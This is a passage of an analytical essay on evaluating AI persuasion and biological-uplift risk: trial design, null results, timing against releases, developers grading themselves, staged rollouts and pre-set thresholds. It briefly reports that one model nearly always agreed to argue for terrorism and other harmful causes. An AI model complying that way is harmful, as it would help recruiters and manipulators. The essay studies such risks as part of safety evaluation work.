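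A ranking can't show whether the top model is dangerous. It would be the same whether the best and worst chatbots moved 2% and 1% of people or 40% and 20%. The comparison with an unrelated video measures the size of the effect, and the comparison with a human advocate's campaign video shows how that effect compares with a form of persuasion society already accepts.

The risk a model poses also depends on whether it will agree to argue for harmful causes. The chatbots in these experiments almost always agreed to argue their side, but the topics were ordinary policies. When Kowal and colleagues asked models to promote clearly harmful causes such as terrorism, Claude Opus 4.5 rarely tried, while Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did. A less persuasive model that complies might therefore be more useful to a terrorist recruiter than a more persuasive one that refuses.

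The researchers conclude that gains in general ability have made models more persuasive. Their experiments don't establish this, because they didn't randomly assign people to models that differed in ability but were otherwise similar. Grok 4 also fits their conclusion poorly, because it persuaded the fewest people overall despite the strong score they cite on a difficult academic test.

### Trials take months and releases take weeks

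The second experiment ended less than a month after Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, and the paper is dated March 2026. By October, Google DeepMind was reporting on Gemini 4. This lag is a bigger problem for trials that last longer than a single conversation.

In an essay for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues describes how long the work took. The research group Active Site ran the trial with 153 novices over eight weeks, during which four new frontier models came out. Four people spent more than a year designing the trial, getting ethical approval, recruiting participants and running it, but companies typically have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of a model's training to its planned release.

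The trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for leading biology benchmarks. METR estimates that one cost about $0.4 million and another $2.9 million. But researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model at little cost, while a new trial needs new participants. The essay argues that teams with the skill to run such studies are harder to find than the money, but it also advertises jobs at Active Site, so its author has an interest in that conclusion.

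Companies used to be able to rule out danger without running a trial, because models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That result can't show whether a novice with the model could do the lab work, so the Active Site trial was needed.

### Reading a null result

The trial doesn't rule out that AI doubled the novices' success rate. But about 7% of novices without AI completed the core tasks, so doubling that rate would add only about 7 percentage points. Calculated from the published counts, the 95% interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a drop of about 10 points to a rise of about 7. This is good evidence against the 15-point rise that outside forecasters had expected, at least for these tasks, participants and models.

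How reassuring this result is depends on how large a rise would be dangerous. The trial supports waiting if only a 15-point rise would call for stronger safeguards, but it is inconclusive if a 5-point rise would be enough.

The result also became less relevant as models improved. Google used preliminary results from the trial as part of its evidence that Gemini 3 Pro did not greatly increase biological risk, but the participants had used Gemini 2.5 Pro and other mid-2025 models. Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Google's earlier models on a benchmark of cloning problems, and the older models had often misled the novices about cloning. Google acknowledged that the trial had used a previous version, and it also relied on other tests.

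Small improvements could matter more than they seem, because a long task can fail at any step. Suppose a task has ten steps, and each succeeds independently with the same probability:

| Success rate at each step | Success rate for the whole task |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A model that helps only a little at each step could turn a task that novices nearly always fail into one they often complete. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, but the example shows why a null result for the whole task can quickly go out of date.

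### Future users may get more out of the same model

A trial measures what its participants manage to do with a model, and later users may manage more. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although the models could read images and might have helped them find mistakes that way. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might gain little from AI at first but succeed after six months of learning to use it.

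Another of their experts said that people often confuse two questions: how well people can use the model now, and how well they could use it in a few years if the company releases it now. A company deciding on a release usually needs to answer the second. Researchers can get closer to that answer by adding a group with weeks of AI practice, or by giving participants tools that outsiders are likely to build around the model.

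The result of a manipulation trial depends on the skill of the manipulator, who writes the chatbot's instructions. Researchers should therefore try several prompts and judge the model by the most effective one. The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, so they should test that prompt again on new participants.

### Developers grade themselves

In the Gemini 3 Pro case, Google designed the trial, set the alert threshold, interpreted the results and released the model. Its ethics board had outside members, but such a board protects participants rather than checking the company's conclusion. Google also paid for independent safety testing of manipulation. The testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy and found few overtly harmful replies, but they examined only the replies, not their effect on people. According to the report,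 only Google's own study measured that effect.

Google's conclusion may still be right, but a company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong reason to prefer the favorable reading of an ambiguous result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives examples from other industries, including the drug company Merck, which for years obscured evidence about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx.

Outside researchers can already test models after release, as the comparison of four companies' models shows. Google DeepMind has published the materials for its manipulation studies, so others can repeat them. Testing before release is harder because it requires the company to share an unfinished model and let outsiders publish what they find. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a contract can guarantee the right to publish, but researchers who depend on a company for access may not be able to negotiate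 one.

### Using cheaper tests between trials

The METR essay proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model. Two trials at $1.9 million each would cost $3.8 million a year, and companies could share the cost. Adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap once the laboratory and staff are in place, but each model needs enough participants. Splitting 153 participants between four models and a control group would leave about 30 in each group.

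This plan works only if the cheap test predicts the trial's result. Suppose two trials show that novices' success rises by 2 points whenever a benchmark score rises by 10. A company could use that ratio to judge its next model, but the ratio may not hold if success suddenly starts to rise faster, as in the ten-step example. Manipulation has no good cheap test yet, since counts of manipulative cues have predicted changes in belief poorly. But a one-session persuasion trial is quick enough to repeat for each major model, and Google tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during its development.

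The essay also limits the proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse. If a trial reveals a danger in a model that runs on the company's servers, the company can tighten its safeguards. It can't do that for an open-weight model once people have downloaded copies, so such a model needs stronger evidence before its release.

### Staged rollouts as experiments

If a company gives a new model to some users before others and chooses the early users at random, the rollout becomes a trial. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that this adds little cost, since many companies already release products in stages.

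A company could give the new version to a random tenth of its users for a month, then survey both those users and users who still have the old one. With 100,000 answers from each group, it could detect a difference of about 0.013 SD, well below the 0.034 SD that eight weeks of covert persuasion produced in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues. It would also be studying people who chose to use the product and what they normally do with it.

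Paskov and colleagues suggest that researchers could also use rollouts in which the company decides the order by region or type of account. These comparisons are weaker than ones based on random selection, because people who pay for early access probably differ from those who don't, and one region may have an election during the rollout.

A staged rollout also exposes real users to possible harm before anyone knows the result, so it suits studies of harms that are mild or that the company can quickly reverse. It can't replace a trial of whether a model helps novices make a weapon. Users should be able to refuse to take part in research on how the model influences them.

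### Setting the threshold before seeing the result

Google DeepMind's framework lets the company change an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. This can be justified when a test turns out to be too easy. But outsiders can't tell a justified change from a convenient one unless the company published the original threshold and its reasons.

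*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that companies state which results would rule a danger in or out, what would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered these criteria in advance. It also recommends that they report how much time they had to interpret the results before releasing the model. The same information would be just as useful in reports on manipulation risk.

For example, a company could decide before a trial that a model is too manipulative if it raises petition signing by 10 percentage points or more compared with flashcards. It would then use the 90% confidence interval, as in an equivalence test:

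| 90% interval | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| Entirely below 10 points | The model has not reached the limit |
| Includes 10 points | The company can't rule out that the model has reached it, so it adds safeguards or collects more data |
| Entirely above 10 points | The model has reached the limit, so it needs safeguards before release |

Google already has a category for models when it can't rule out that they have reached a critical level, and it says it applies safeguards to them.

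Under this rule, the decision depends partly on sample size. Suppose 40% of people sign after talking to the AI and 34% after reading the cards, as in Google DeepMind's larger trial. With 210 and 189 people in the groups, the interval for the difference would be about −2 to 14 points, and the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the limit. With 1,100 people in each group, it would be about 3 to 9 points, and the model would pass.

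The 10-point limit is invented, and nobody has shown how many extra signatures in a trial correspond to severe harm outside it. Publishing a limit doesn't solve that problem, but it lets other people challenge the number before a product launch depends on it. Companies also need safeguards ready before they see the result. According to the METR essay, recent filters for dangerous questions about weapons probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to show a danger may have to choose between delaying a release and going ahead without safeguards.
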